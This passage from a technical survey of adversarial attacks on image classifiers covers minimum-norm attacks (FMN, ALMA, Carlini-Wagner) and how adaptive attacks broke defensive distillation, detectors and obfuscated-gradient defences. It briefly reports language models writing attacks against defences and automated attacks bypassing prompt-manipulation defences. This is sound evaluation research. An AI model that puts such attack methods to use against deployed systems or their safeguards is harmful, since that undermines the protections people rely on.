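- If the current image is adversarial, $\epsilon$ becomes $(1-\gamma)\epsilon$ or the distance of the closest adversarial example so far, whichever is smaller.

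The norm $q$ depends on the distance used. For L2 it is the ordinary length of the gradient. For L-infinity it is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, which follows from the same linear reasoning as FGSM's signed step. In the linear example, the first estimate is $2/4 = 0.5$, which is the exact distance. *HO-FMN* (2024), a paper on tuning the attack's settings, describes a version that starts with no limit.

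After setting the limit, FMN takes a gradient step and projects the perturbation back if it exceeds the limit. DDN also stretches perturbations that are smaller than the limit, which works badly for distances such as L0. FMN gradually reduces $\gamma$ to 0.0001, so its oscillations across the boundary shrink.

Pintor and colleagues compared the L2 attacks on 1,000 images per dataset. They ran each attack with several settings and kept the best result for each image. The table gives the median distance after 1,000 forward passes and, in brackets, the average number of passes an attack needed to come within 10% of its own final distance.

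| Network | Carlini-Wagner | DDN | FMN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, undefended | 1.49 (110) | 1.46 (12) | 1.41 (16) |
| MNIST, PGD-trained | 4.22 (799) | 1.71 (136) | 1.23 (94) |
| MNIST, DDN-trained | 2.78 (335) | 2.56 (15) | 2.50 (16) |
| CIFAR-10, PGD-trained | 0.67 (67) | 0.64 (13) | 0.61 (28) |
| CIFAR-10, DDN-trained | 0.91 (33) | 0.91 (4) | 0.91 (7) |

A step of FMN took about as long as a step of the Carlini-Wagner attack, so the saving comes from needing fewer steps.

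The figure of 4.22 for the PGD-trained MNIST network is partly due to a shortened search. Rony and colleagues had measured a median of 2.11 on what appears to be the same network, with up to 10,000 iterations per value of $c$. In this comparison each value got at most 250 iterations, so 1,000 passes covered only about four full runs. The Carlini-Wagner attack also depended more on its settings than FMN did. When the same settings had to be used for every image, its median on the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network rose from 0.67 to 0.86, while FMN's rose from 0.61 to 0.67.

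### Augmented Lagrangian attacks

Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, kept the sum of a distance and a penalty but made the weight adjust itself during the run. Their attack, ALMA, divides the correct class's lead by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, as in the DLR loss. This ratio $d$ is negative when the model errs. The attack minimises $D(x,x') + P(d)$, where

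$$P(d) = \begin{cases} \mu d + \mu\rho d^2 + \tfrac{1}{6}\rho^2 d^3 & \text{if } d \ge 0 \\ \dfrac{\mu d}{1-\rho d} & \text{if } d < 0 \end{cases}$$

At the decision boundary, the slope of this penalty is $\mu$, so $\mu$ does the job of $c$. At each step, the attack computes the slope at the current image and moves $\mu$ part of the way towards it:

$$\mu \leftarrow 0.9\,\mu + 0.1\,P'(d)$$

Suppose $\mu$ and $\rho$ are both 1. If the model still classifies the input correctly, with $d = 0.5$, the penalty's slope is 2.125 and $\mu$ rises to 1.11. If the model misclassifies the input, with $d = -0.5$, the slope is 0.44 and $\mu$ falls to 0.94. The parameter $\rho$ controls how sharply the penalty bends. Every ten steps, the attack multiplies $\rho$ by 1.2 if it has found no adversarial example and $d$ has fallen by less than 5%.

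The method is named after the Lagrange multiplier, the penalty weight at which the gradients of the distance and the weighted penalty cancel at the solution. In the linear example, with squared distance and the plain margin, that weight is 0.25, the smallest $c$ that worked.

A textbook augmented Lagrangian method solves each problem almost completely before it changes $\mu$, which would again require many long runs. ALMA changes $\mu$ at every step, and averaging keeps $\mu$ from fluctuating sharply. On one MNIST digit, the final distance was 2.13 without averaging and 1.71 with it. The averaging weights are 0.9 and 0.1 for runs of 1,000 steps, and both are 0.5 for runs of 100 steps.

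The next table compares 1,000 steps of ALMA with nine Carlini-Wagner runs of up to 10,000 iterations each. The ImageNet row is a geometric mean over three networks.

| Network | Carlini-Wagner: median L2 | Forward passes | ALMA: median L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, undefended | 1.35 | 90,000 | 1.32 |
| MNIST, trained against L-infinity attacks | 2.28 | 90,000 | 1.55 |
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 0.10 | 90,000 | 0.09 |
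| CIFAR-10, trained against L-infinity attacks | 0.70 | 71,602 | 0.67 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L2 attacks | 0.95 | 73,869 | 0.92 |
| ImageNet, three networks | 0.57 | 67,479 | 0.35 |

More computation would probably not close most of these gaps. Increasing the iterations per value of $c$ from 1,000 to 10,000 left the Carlini-Wagner averages on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet unchanged to two decimals, though it helped on the MNIST network trained against L-infinity attacks, where the median fell from 3.32 to 2.28.

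On a fourth MNIST network, trained for provable robustness, the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded on only 2.6% of digits, even with no limit on distance. The attack must have missed adversarial examples that exist, because ALMA succeeded on every digit, with a median distance of 1.26. DDN had a lower median distance, 0.97, but failed on 0.7% of digits.

### AttackBench and equal computation

The researchers who proposed the attacks above also chose the settings for the older attacks. AttackBench limits every attack to 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, or about 1,000 ordinary steps. Most Carlini-Wagner implementations default to 10,000 steps for each value of $c$, so Cinà and colleagues shortened the runs to fit the whole search within the limit.

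The benchmark takes the closest adversarial example that any attack found for each image and draws the curve of accuracy against budget from these distances. An attack's optimality score measures how near its own curve comes to this one:

$$\text{optimality} = \frac{B - A_{\text{attack}}}{B - A_{\text{best}}}$$

Here $A$ is the area under a curve, up to the budget at which the best curve reaches zero, and $B$ is that budget times the model's ordinary accuracy. With $B = 0.9$, a best area of 0.30 and an attack's area of 0.36, the score is $0.54/0.60$, or 90%.

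The table gives L2 scores in per cent for five CIFAR-10 networks, with the software library in brackets.

| Attack | Undefended | Certified defence | Confidence-calibrated training | Obfuscated gradients | Adversarial training with augmented data | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDN (AdvLib) | 98.0 | 88.7 | 98.0 | 83.2 | 96.6 | 92.9 |
| FMN (AdvLib) | 97.5 | 85.2 | 93.7 | 81.2 | 96.4 | 90.8 |
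| ALMA (AdvLib) | 98.9 | 82.8 | 62.5 | 37.6 | 98.4 | 76.0 |
| Carlini-Wagner (AdvLib) | 96.0 | 58.2 | 81.3 | 79.0 | 94.4 | 81.8 |
| Carlini-Wagner (Foolbox) | 95.8 | 58.3 | 77.0 | 67.3 | 94.4 | 78.6 |
| Carlini-Wagner (CleverHans) | 95.5 | 44.0 | 95.2 | 61.2 | 95.5 | 78.3 |
| Carlini-Wagner (ART) | 84.8 | 46.6 | 88.6 | 58.0 | 68.8 | 69.4 |
| Carlini-Wagner (TorchAttacks) | 65.3 | 60.3 | 44.8 | 69.3 | 84.4 | 64.8 |

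The better versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack come within about three points of the best score on the undefended network and on the one with augmented data. They are far behind on the certified defence, and no version is in the overall top five for L2. ALMA does badly on two defences, which brings its average below that of the best Carlini-Wagner version, so avoiding the search over $c$ doesn't guarantee a stronger attack.

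The choice of library can matter more than the choice of attack. On the network with confidence-calibrated training, the Carlini-Wagner attack scores from 44.8% to 95.2% depending on the library. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) version appears to compute the gradients of the two logits separately, which uses up the limit faster. The TorchAttacks version stopped after about 200 forward passes on the undefended network. AttackBench records the best example from every run, so the gaps cannot come from versions that return a worse example than the best they found.

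For L-infinity, an attack labelled CW was among the five worst, and its ART version averaged 62.5%. This result may not apply to the original L-infinity attack, because an early ART release used the name for a fixed-budget attack.

AttackBench's limit of 2,000 passes puts the Carlini-Wagner attack at a disadvantage, because the attack was designed to run for tens of thousands of iterations. The benchmark therefore measures how well the attack performs with limited computation, rather than at full strength. But in the ALMA comparison, the Carlini-Wagner attack had up to 90 times as many steps and still found no closer adversarial examples on average.

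By 2026 some comparisons no longer included the Carlini-Wagner attack. Scionis and colleagues left it out but tested DDN, FMN and ALMA for L2. They built combinations of attacks by repeatedly adding whichever attack gave the largest improvement per query, where a query is one forward or backward pass. Their L2 combinations give ALMA 1,000 queries, or 3,000 in the largest combination, and leave out DDN and FMN. That omission doesn't show that DDN and FMN are weak, because the procedure also skips attacks that mostly repeat what the others find.

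### When a minimum-norm attack is the better tool

A minimum-norm attack is most useful when a researcher wants the whole curve of accuracy against budget. Scionis and colleagues compared their combinations with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that tests one budget at a time. With 4,000 queries per image, their L2 combination came at least as close as AutoAttack to the best known curve on 12 of 13 models they had not used to build the combination. AutoAttack used up to 7,006 queries on these models for a single budget.

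The advantage disappears at one standard L-infinity budget. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy on 8 of the 13 models, even when the combination had 12,000 queries, although the average difference was only 0.2 points. A fixed-budget attack with a search over $\epsilon$ can also produce a good curve. In AttackBench, Auto-PGD used this way tied with DDN for L2 on CIFAR-10 and beat every minimum-norm attack for L-infinity. On ImageNet, DDN came first for L2, and a targeted version of Auto-PGD came first for L-infinity.

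The other case is a distance with no agreed budget, such as LPIPS, which compares two images by the features a neural network extracts from them and is meant to match human judgements of similarity. DDN works only for L2, and FMN needs a projection onto the permitted region, which is not readily available for such distances. A penalty attack only needs the distance to have a usable gradient.

Rony and colleagues compared ALMA, using LPIPS as the distance, with a Carlini-Wagner attack modified to use LPIPS instead of L2. On CIFAR-10, the Carlini-Wagner version found closer adversarial examples, with an average median distance of 0.0047 compared with 0.0060 for ALMA, but it used 6,658 forward passes compared with ALMA's 1,000. On ImageNet, ALMA found closer examples, at 0.0113 compared with 0.0207, and used fewer forward passes.

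## What the attack revealed about published defences

The Carlini-Wagner attack became a standard test because it broke defences that had stopped earlier attacks. The first was defensive distillation, a training method that Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues introduced in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015). They reported that it cut an existing attack's success rate on MNIST from about 95% to 0.5%.

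### How defensive distillation works

Distillation trains one network on the outputs of another. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced it to pass a large network's knowledge to a smaller one. The defensive version uses two networks of the same size and adds a constant $T$, the temperature, to the softmax function:

$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j/T}}$$

A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. Logits of 5, 2 and 1 give probabilities of 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02 at a temperature of 1, but 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 at a temperature of 100. The training has four steps:

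1. Train a first network, the teacher, on the ordinary labels at a high temperature.
2. Run the teacher on every training image at the same temperature and save its probabilities as "soft labels".
3. Train a second network of the same design on the soft labels, again at that temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network to classify new images.

A soft label for a badly written 7 might give 7 a probability of 60% and 1 a probability of 40%. Papernot and colleagues expected a network trained on such labels to fit the training images less tightly, so that small changes to an image would affect the network's output less.

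They tested this with JSMA, which changes a few pixels by a large amount, and let it alter up to 112 values per image. For each network, they attacked 100 images, targeting each of the nine wrong classes in turn. The table shows the share of these 900 attacks that succeeded.

| Training temperature | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
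| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Accuracy on ordinary images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. The gradients that JSMA relies on also shrank. At a temperature of 100, their average size was below $10^{-40}$ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 without distillation. Papernot and colleagues took this as evidence that distillation had made the network less sensitive to small changes.

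### Why the earlier attacks failed

Carlini and Wagner found a simpler cause for the tiny gradients, which is the size of the logits. During training, the softmax function divides every logit by $T$, so the network learns to produce logits about $T$ times larger, and they stay large when the temperature returns to 1. The sum of their absolute values averaged 5.8 on an ordinary network and 482 on one distilled at a temperature of 100. One class then gets a probability of almost exactly 1, and the gradients of the probabilities usually round to zero, as they did in the ballot classifiers, although larger logits alone don't make a network more robust.

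Rounding stopped DeepFool, L-BFGS with cross-entropy, and the probability-based form of JSMA, the one Papernot and colleagues had run. L-BFGS works again if the attacker switches to the margin loss or divides the logits by $T$ before applying softmax.

The form of JSMA that uses logits fails for another reason. It gives equal weight to changes in every logit, although a rise from −100 to −90 has almost no effect on the probabilities. If changing a pixel raised the target's logit by 10 and the least likely class's logit by 15, JSMA would reject that pixel. Distillation makes the problem worse by enlarging these irrelevant changes.

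A month before they published their own attack, Carlini and Wagner (2016) repaired JSMA in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. They divided the logits by $T$, used the gradients of the resulting probabilities, and simplified the rule for choosing pixels. The repaired attack succeeded on 96.4% of images against a distilled MNIST network and changed 36.4 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded on 86% and changed 45 pixels. The distilled network was no harder to fool, though the comparison is a little unfair because Carlini and Wagner had adapted the attack to distillation.

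FGSM is an exception. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016) reports that distillation also protects against FGSM, and dividing the logits by $T$ does not restore the attack. Carlini and Wagner could not explain this.

### The Carlini-Wagner attack on distilled networks

All three versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack reached the target class every time on distilled MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. That success rate was measured without a limit on how much the attack could change an image, so the table gives the mean distances between the original and altered images for random target classes.

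| Distance | MNIST, undefended | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, undefended | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L-infinity | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation "added almost no value". This fits the MNIST results, where the distances rose by 13% to 25%. It fits the CIFAR-10 results less well, since the L2 distance rose by 82% and the L-infinity distance by 77%.

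The changes were still very small. An L2 distance of 0.60, spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by less than 3 of 255 steps. Adversarial training has a much larger effect than distillation. In the tests of ALMA, it raised the Carlini-Wagner attack's median L2 distance on CIFAR-10 about sevenfold. Distillation therefore did not provide the security its designers had reported, though it may have had a modest effect on CIFAR-10. Because each column covers only one network, chance differences in training could also account for part of the gap.

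Carlini and Wagner also trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and measured the mean L2 distance of the adversarial examples at each temperature. The correlation between temperature and distance was −0.05, so a higher temperature did not move the adversarial examples further away. Raising the temperature over the same range had cut JSMA's success rate from 91% to about 0.5%, but it had not made the networks more robust.

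An attacker can also fool a distilled network without using its gradients. Carlini and Wagner made adversarial examples on an undefended MNIST network and tested them on a distilled one. Nearly all transferred once $\kappa$ reached 40, whereas a $\kappa$ of 20 was enough between two undefended networks. The images had to lie further beyond the first network's boundary, which fits the slightly larger distances on the distilled network. Carlini and Wagner recommend this transfer test for other defences too, because it works even if a defence blocks gradients completely.

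### Ten detectors of adversarial images

Other researchers tried to detect adversarial examples and reject them instead of classifying them correctly. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner tested ten such detectors from seven papers. They first ran the L2 attack unchanged on the classifier alone, as an attacker who did not know about the detector would. They then adapted the attack so that a single image would fool both the classifier and the detector.

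The table shows mean L2 distances. The baseline for an undefended MNIST network was 2.05. Principal components are patterns of pixels, ordered by how much the training images vary along them.

| How the detector works | Result with the unchanged attack | Result with knowledge of the defence |
|---|---|---|
| An extra "adversarial" class in the classifier | Caught 98.5% on MNIST | 100% success at 2.26 on MNIST |
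| A second network that examines the image | Caught 98% on MNIST | 100% success at 2.31 on MNIST |
| A second network that examines the classifier's inner layers | Caught 81% on CIFAR-10, with 28% false alarms | Distance rose from 0.169 to 0.227 on CIFAR-10 |
| Principal components of the image | Worked on MNIST but not CIFAR-10 | Attack succeeded by changing only the main components |
| A classifier that receives only the main components | – | Easier to fool than an ordinary convolutional network |
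| Principal components of the inner layers | Caught 62% on MNIST, with 37% false alarms | No adaptation needed |
| A statistical test on whole sets of images | Missed sets of 100 on MNIST and 10,000 on CIFAR-10 | No adaptation needed |
| Similarity to training images in the last hidden layer | Worked on MNIST but not CIFAR-10 | Success at 3.81 on MNIST |
| Disagreement between randomly altered copies of the network | Caught 75% on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 | 98% success, at 3.68 on MNIST and 1.1 on CIFAR-10 |
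| Blurring the image first | Undid 80% of low-confidence examples | No increase in distance |

Even against the unchanged attack, six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had reported, partly because the designers had used weaker attacks. The detector that examines inner layers caught 99% of images from FGSM and JSMA but only 81% from the Carlini-Wagner attack, and it raised many false alarms.

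Some detectors also depended on peculiarities of MNIST. The border pixels of an MNIST digit are almost always black, and adversarial examples usually brighten them slightly. The detector based on the image's principal components was detecting this difference, which does not exist in CIFAR-10 photographs.

With the adapted attacks, Carlini and Wagner found that five detectors gave no extra robustness, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. They considered the detector based on random copies the only one they had not completely broken, because it increased the distance on CIFAR-10 about fivefold, though people still could not see the changes.

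The attacker did not always need the defended network's parameters. To attack the detector with an extra class, Carlini and Wagner trained their own copy on half of the data and generated adversarial images against the copy. These images fooled the defender's network 98% of the time, at a mean distance of 5.3, compared with 5.1 for the same kind of transfer between undefended networks.

### Why each defence needed its own objective

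Minimising the margin loss is enough to attack a classifier that has no detector, but a detector may still reject an image that fools the classifier.

For the second network that examines the image, Carlini and Wagner treated "adversarial" as an additional class. If $Z(x)_i$ are the classifier's logits and $Z_D(x)$ is the detector's output, which is positive when it flags an image, the additional logit is

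$$Z(x)_{N+1} = \big(Z_D(x) + 1\big) \cdot \max_i Z(x)_i$$

Suppose the classifier's highest logit is 10. A detector output of 0.3 makes the additional logit 13, so the input is classified as adversarial, while an output of −0.2 makes it 8, so the input keeps the classifier's label. Carlini and Wagner could run the usual attack on the enlarged set of logits. They chose this formula because it is mostly linear, which allows a single value of $c$ to work throughout the search.

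The same approach failed against the detector based on random copies, which still caught 60% of the images. This detector runs the network 30 times with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units, and flags an image if the answers vary too much. The measure of disagreement is calculated from probabilities, and its size changes too much for any one value of $c$ to work. Carlini and Wagner then drew a set of fixed dropout patterns and added up the margin losses of the resulting networks, so that one image had to fool them all. This raised the success rate to 98%.

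They had written both attacks for this detector, but only the second worked. If they had stopped after the first, the detector would have appeared to withstand an adaptive attack, meaning one designed for the defence under test.

The detector based on the last hidden layer required another objective. It flags images that are unlike the training images of the class the network assigns them. Carlini and Wagner added a penalty that falls to zero once the image resembles that class more closely than half of its training images do. They ran the attack in two phases, first fooling the classifier and then the detector, which let them use a different $c$ for each.

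### Obfuscated gradients

A defence can also leave the objective intact but make its gradient useless. Athalye and colleagues call this "obfuscated gradients" when it results from the defence's design. They examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and Athalye and colleagues circumvented six of these completely and one partially.

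The attacks kept the Carlini-Wagner objective for L2 budgets and used PGD for L-infinity budgets. The main change was in how the attack obtains its gradient. The table lists the seven defences and the accuracy each retained within its own budget.

| Defence | Problem for the attack | Solution | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, which turns pixel values into strings of 0s and 1s | Output changes in jumps | Smooth substitute for the gradient | 0% |
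| Image transformations such as JPEG compression | Many have no usable gradient, and some are random | Substitute gradient and averaging | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality, which compares an input with its neighbours | Detector flags low-confidence examples | High-confidence examples | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning, which drops random units | Gradient changes at every run | Averaging over 10 runs | 0% |
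| Random resizing and padding | Gradient changes at every run | Averaging over many transformations | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which moves an image towards more probable ones | Gradient vanishes over many repeated steps | Substitute gradient | 9% |
| Defense-GAN, which replaces an image with a generated one | Gradient passes through a long optimisation | Substitute gradient | 55% |

Thermometer encoding with ten levels turns a pixel of 0.66 into 1111110000, which masks the gradient just as rounding pixels to a few grey levels does. Athalye and colleagues replaced the encoding's jumps with gradual slopes only when computing the gradient.

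The designers had combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10. In their own tests, images transferred from another model had reduced accuracy further, to 67%, which is a warning sign of masked gradients. The new attack reduced accuracy to 30%, below the 47% that Athalye and colleagues measured for ordinary adversarial training. Adding the encoding had weakened adversarial training, probably because the designers had used training examples from an attack that could not find the encoding's weaknesses.

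An attacker facing a random defence has to average gradients over several runs, because each run gives a different gradient and a step that fools one random version of the network may not fool the next. The original evaluation of stochastic activation pruning used a single gradient step, whereas Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten runs before every step. The paper that introduced random resizing dismissed an attack over many transformations as computationally impossible, but that attack reduced accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

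The two defences that did not obfuscate gradients both used adversarial training. One was the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues. The other was the cascade training of Na and colleagues, who had run the Carlini-Wagner attack on their own network and reported an accuracy of only 16% at a budget of 0.015. Athalye and colleagues measured 15%, so the strong attack had given a less impressive but accurate figure for the defence.

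*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that adversarial training scales poorly to large models, does not carry over to other kinds of attack, and lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Methods that prove robustness by adding random noise avoid the uncertainty of testing, but their guarantees typically cover only changes too small for people to notice.

### What an unchanged attack can show

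In their 2019 guidelines, Carlini and colleagues recommend the Carlini-Wagner attack as a starting point for L2 and PGD for L-infinity. They warn against running either attack only with its default settings, because researchers developed the attacks and their settings on existing models, and a new defence may interfere with them in a new way.

Under the guidelines, researchers should instead attack the complete defence, adapt the loss to it, and try attacks that do not need its gradients. The guidelines describe resistance to an attacker who is unaware of the defence as a bare minimum. Carlini and Wagner included such an attacker in their study of detectors only because they wanted to show that some detectors failed even this test. They later regretted not saying so clearly, and asked researchers not to cite the study to justify testing only against such an attacker.

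Running the Carlini-Wagner attack unchanged can show that a defence fails, but it provides little evidence that a defence works. If the attack finds misclassified images close to the originals, the defence has failed, as distillation did. If it finds none, the defence may still be vulnerable to an attack adapted to it. The detector based on random copies caught 95% of the unchanged attack's images on CIFAR-10, but an adapted attack then defeated it.

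The paper must also state which network it attacked. The detector with an extra class caught 98.5% of adversarial images generated against the original classifier. When Carlini and Wagner ran the same attack using the logits of the network with the extra class, it succeeded every time.

Carlini and Wagner advise researchers to find out why an attack failed. Inspecting a distilled network's logits or gradients would have exposed the rounding problem. The 2019 guidelines include a checklist of similar problems, but Carlini and colleagues warn that an ineffective defence could pass every item. Some of the strongest defences, including PGD training, did not satisfy the whole list.

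Even researchers who try to adapt their attacks can stop too early. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* examines thirteen defences from leading conferences whose designers had attempted adaptive evaluations, and circumvents all of them. No single strategy would have worked on all of them, and the paper concludes that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

### Automating the evaluation

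Others have tried to automate the construction of adaptive attacks anyway. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) mentions a tool that Yao and colleagues developed for this in 2021. Language models offer a more flexible approach because they can read a defence's code and write an attack for it.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could break 75 implementations of image defences, 51 from real research code and 24 from a course with simplified code. An attack counted as successful if it reduced accuracy to less than half its original value. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best result on the real code, breaking 11 of the 51 defences. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 course exercises but far fewer of the real defences.

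The researchers had the models work in four stages, which showed where the models got stuck. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defences to run in the required form and made 22 of them differentiable. It then produced working FGSM attacks on 13 and working multi-step attacks on 11. In one case it gave a step that had no gradient a made-up one, the sum of the input pixels, which was useless for finding adversarial examples. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of the TensorFlow library, mainly because the models kept calling functions that did not exist in that version.

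These results show that some adaptive attacks can be automated, contrary to the 2020 conclusion. They are a poor guide to what automation can achieve in late 2026, because language models have become much better at programming since the test. The benchmark also counts an attack as successful if it halves the accuracy, whereas a full evaluation should find the lowest accuracy possible.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that automated attacks also systematically bypassed defences meant to stop people from manipulating language models through prompts, but that adding human attackers was still valuable.

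Some newer defence papers still rely on weak testing. *Dashed Line Defense* shows that adaptive attacks can bypass leading defences that alter a model's output scores to mislead black-box attackers. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) finds the same weakness in privacy research, where attackers try to reconstruct a model's training data. Researchers had tested defences with fixed attacks and settings, and attacks with simple adaptations recovered substantially more of the data.

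*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) tests its defence more carefully. The defence adds a consistent bias to the scores an attacker sees, and the paper tests it with two adaptive attacks, reporting the stronger attack's result as its main finding. But both attacks come from earlier papers and still follow the biased scores. An attacker who knew about the bias would try to estimate and remove it, and an attack that did this would be a more informative test.

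## What the CW column actually contains

Many tables of robust accuracy have a column or row labelled CW, C&W or CW∞ beside those for FGSM and PGD. Some of these figures come from the Carlini-Wagner attack. Others come from PGD with the margin loss, which has a budget but no constant $c$, or from an L2 attack with one fixed value of $c$. The figures can differ widely. For TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, published CW figures on CIFAR-10 range from 54% to 81% at almost the same budget.

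### Where the label comes from

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues were already using the label CW for an attack that used PGD to minimise the loss Carlini and Wagner had suggested. They used CW+ for the same attack with $\kappa = 50$. The table gives the accuracy of their networks, first under direct attack and then on images made to fool a separately trained copy.

| Attack | MNIST, direct | MNIST, from a copy | CIFAR-10, direct | CIFAR-10, from a copy |
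|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with cross-entropy | 93.2% | 96.0% | 45.8% (20 steps) | 64.2% (7 steps) |
| CW | 94.0% | 97.0% | 46.8% (30 steps) | 78.7% (30 steps) |
| CW+ | 93.9% | 96.4% | – | – |

Every MNIST attack in the table used 40 steps and one start. Under direct attack, CW was about one point weaker than PGD with cross-entropy on both datasets, even though it ran for ten more steps on CIFAR-10.

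Like other forms of PGD, this attack has no $c$, because the budget already limits the size of the change.

The value of $\kappa$ also makes little difference to a direct attack. Until the image crosses the decision boundary, the loss has the same gradient for every $\kappa \ge 0$, so two runs from the same start follow the same path to the first error. Different random starts could explain the gap between 94.0% and 93.9%, which is about ten test images.

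Setting $\kappa$ to zero in the Carlini-Wagner attack makes the images less likely to fool another network. This probably explains why the CW images transferred poorly on CIFAR-10, and why a $\kappa$ of 50 helped slightly on MNIST.

### PGD with the margin loss

In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020), Wu, Xia and Wang define their CW∞ column as the L-infinity version of the CW loss, optimised with 100 steps of PGD. Their method, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), changes both the images and the network's weights in the most harmful direction during training. They tested it with five earlier defences on CIFAR-10, at an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The table gives the results for those defences without AWP.

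| Defence | No attack | PGD, 100 steps | CW∞ | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 86.07% | 55.79% | 54.19% | 52.60% |
| TRADES | 84.65% | 56.07% | 54.20% | 53.08% |
| MART | 84.17% | 57.88% | 54.58% | 51.10% |
| Adversarial pre-training | 87.89% | 56.80% | 55.95% | 54.92% |
| Robust self-training | 89.69% | 62.22% | 60.47% | 59.53% |

TRADES adds a penalty for predictions that change when an attack perturbs the image. MART gives more weight to images that the network misclassifies. Robust self-training also trains on unlabelled images, after a first network has labelled them.

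In every row, the CW∞ figure is lower than the PGD figure and higher than the AutoAttack figure. PGD and CW∞ both take 100 steps, so the gap between them, from 0.9 to 3.3 points, comes mainly from the change of loss. Part of it may also arise because each figure is the best that the defence reached against that attack at any point during training, so two figures in the same row may describe different versions of a network.

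Several papers from 2026 use the name in the same way. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* defines the "CW attack" by the untargeted margin loss alone, under an L-infinity limit. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* describes a "Carlini-Wagner ($\ell_\infty$) margin attack" with a budget of 1/255. It treats this as a different kind of attack from PGD, but says that a margin objective replaces cross-entropy, which is consistent with PGD using a different loss.

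*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) uses less confusing terms. It calls PGD the attack and lists cross-entropy and the Carlini-Wagner loss as the two objectives PGD typically maximises. *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (2021) also makes it clear that its columns compare losses, labelling them CE for cross-entropy, CW for the margin loss and DLR for the rescaled margin.

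### An L2 attack with one value of c

In other tables, the figure comes from the L2 version of the Carlini-Wagner attack without the search over $c$. Rozenberg, Elidan and El-Yaniv (2019), in *MadNet*, tested a defence that moves the classes further apart inside the network and makes the network less sensitive to small changes. They used 1,000 iterations, a $\kappa$ of zero and one binary search step, so the attack used only its initial value of $c$. On CIFAR-10, they also limited the change to any pixel to 0.03.

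The table gives their CIFAR-10 results. Mustafa and colleagues had designed an earlier defence that also separates the classes.

| Network | No attack | c = 0.001 | c = 0.01 | c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 93% | 30.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Mustafa and colleagues | 90.5% | 84.3% | 63.5% | 41.1% |
| MadNet | 94.2% | 79.3% | 68.5% | 63.7% |
| Mustafa and colleagues, with adversarial training | 91.9% | 91.3% | 73.7% | 60.5% |
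| MadNet, with adversarial training | 92.1% | 93.4% | 92.4% | 81.2% |

In the original table, the undefended network is labelled CE because Rozenberg and colleagues trained it with ordinary cross-entropy. A reader could easily think CE means an attack that uses cross-entropy, as it does in the 2021 comparison of losses.

The undefended network appears to keep 30.5% of its accuracy at $c = 0.001$ and none at $c = 0.01$, although its weights are the same in both tests. At the lower value, the attack produces a change too small to fool the network on many images, as it did in the linear example when $c$ was below 0.25.

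The choice of $c$ also changes which defence looks better. Without adversarial training, the defence by Mustafa and colleagues beats MadNet by five points at $c = 0.001$, but trails it by five points at 0.01 and by more than 22 points at 0.1.

The limit of 0.03 also complicates the results, because a high $c$ can produce changes that exceed it. When Rozenberg and colleagues removed the limit, the accuracy of the adversarially trained MadNet at $c = 0.1$ fell from 81.2% to 61.5%. On MNIST at $c = 10$, it fell from 97.9% to 71.6%. These lower figures are still not good estimates of robustness, because without a limit they measure only the share of images on which the attack failed.

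Rozenberg and colleagues also calculated the percentages using only 1,000 images that the network had classified correctly before the attack. This is why the adversarially trained MadNet can score 93.4% under attack but only 92.1% without one. Robust accuracy normally counts images that the network misclassifies without an attack as errors. By that measure, the undefended network's 30.5% would be about 28%.

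*Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* tested what appears to be the same defence by Mustafa and colleagues with a stronger attack. The defence's accuracy was 19.12% when the attack used cross-entropy and 0.10% when it used the margin loss. The budgets and training may differ from those in the MadNet tests, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that the 41% to 84% in the table is due more to a weak attack than to a robust network.

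### An L2 attack with an L-infinity limit

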